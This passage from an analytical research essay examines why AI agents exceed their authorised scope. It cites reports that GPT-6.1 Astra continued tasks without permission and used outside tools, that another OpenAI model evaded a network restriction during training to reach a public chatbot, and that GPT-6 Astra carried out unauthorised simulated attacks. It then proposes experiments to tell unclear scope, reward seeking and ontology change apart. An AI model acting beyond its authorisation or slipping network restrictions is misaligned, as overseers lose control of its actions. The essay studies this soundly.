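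The evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra is thinner. OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026, before its planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in communicating what it had done. In tests, it sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

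It was also less likely to leave a task unfinished. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its scope and having it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. This suggests that training a model to persist can weaken its restraint even if it understands its limits as well as before, which would be a simpler explanation than a changed ontology. OpenAI still plans to investigate the cause of the regression, so the trade-off is a plausible explanation but not an established one.

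During training on 20 September, a separate OpenAI model got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The article doesn't establish whether the model understood that the restriction covered what it was doing, so we can't tell whether it disregarded the restriction or misunderstood it.

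Reports conflict on whether the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that it does. But Mint reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

Both findings could be right, because a completed attack requires ability as well as willingness. As an invented example, suppose each model attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 15% of its attempts while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 75%. Their rates of completed attacks would be 6% and 30%, with no difference in restraint. Researchers should therefore count attempts and completions separately. Even a real rise in attempts would not show whether the model had misunderstood its scope or disregarded it.

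### What would identify a change of ontology

The competing explanations predict different things about how an agent would classify its own action, if it answered honestly, and about what would make it stop.

| Explanation | The agent's likely classification of the act | Change that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear scope | Permitted, or uncertain | A clearer instruction |
| Faulty test | Forbidden, or permitted as the only way to finish | A task with a legitimate solution |
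| Reward seeking | Forbidden | No reward for the act |
| Changed ontology | Permitted or undefined, because the old bound doesn't cover the new description | The same bound restated in the new model's terms |

Unclear scope and a changed ontology are hard to tell apart because a better instruction would fix either, but comparing versions of the agent can distinguish them. If the instruction was always unclear, an earlier version should misread it in the same way. If the ontology changed, the earlier version should apply the bound correctly to every case it can describe, and the errors should begin when a later version starts to make a new distinction.

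Goal misgeneralization can also look like an ontological crisis. In that case, the agent could distinguish the cart from the load all along, but its training never showed which one mattered. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the earlier version of the agent didn't distinguish them. A probe of that version's activations could help, but only a simple one, because a flexible probe may find a distinction that the network doesn't use.

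According to The Decoder, METR proposes investigating the root causes of such incidents by asking whether a behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement-learning runs and whether it emerged suddenly. Answering these questions requires saved versions of the model from different stages of training. A sudden start would not be enough to establish the cause, because a new ability can also appear suddenly.

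Researchers could test for an ontology change directly with a small agent in the cart's world. They would first train it to keep out of the street while the cart and the load always moved together. They would then train it to predict the two separately, without new instructions about the street or a reward for using it. At each stage they would record whether the agent could distinguish the load's position from the cart's, how it classified the state with only the load in the street, and whether it went there when given an errand. They would train a second agent for just as long in a world where the load never came off. If only the first agent began to break the bound, and only after it had learned the distinction, the new ontology would be the likely cause. They could check this by restating the bound in terms of both positions and seeing whether the violations stopped.
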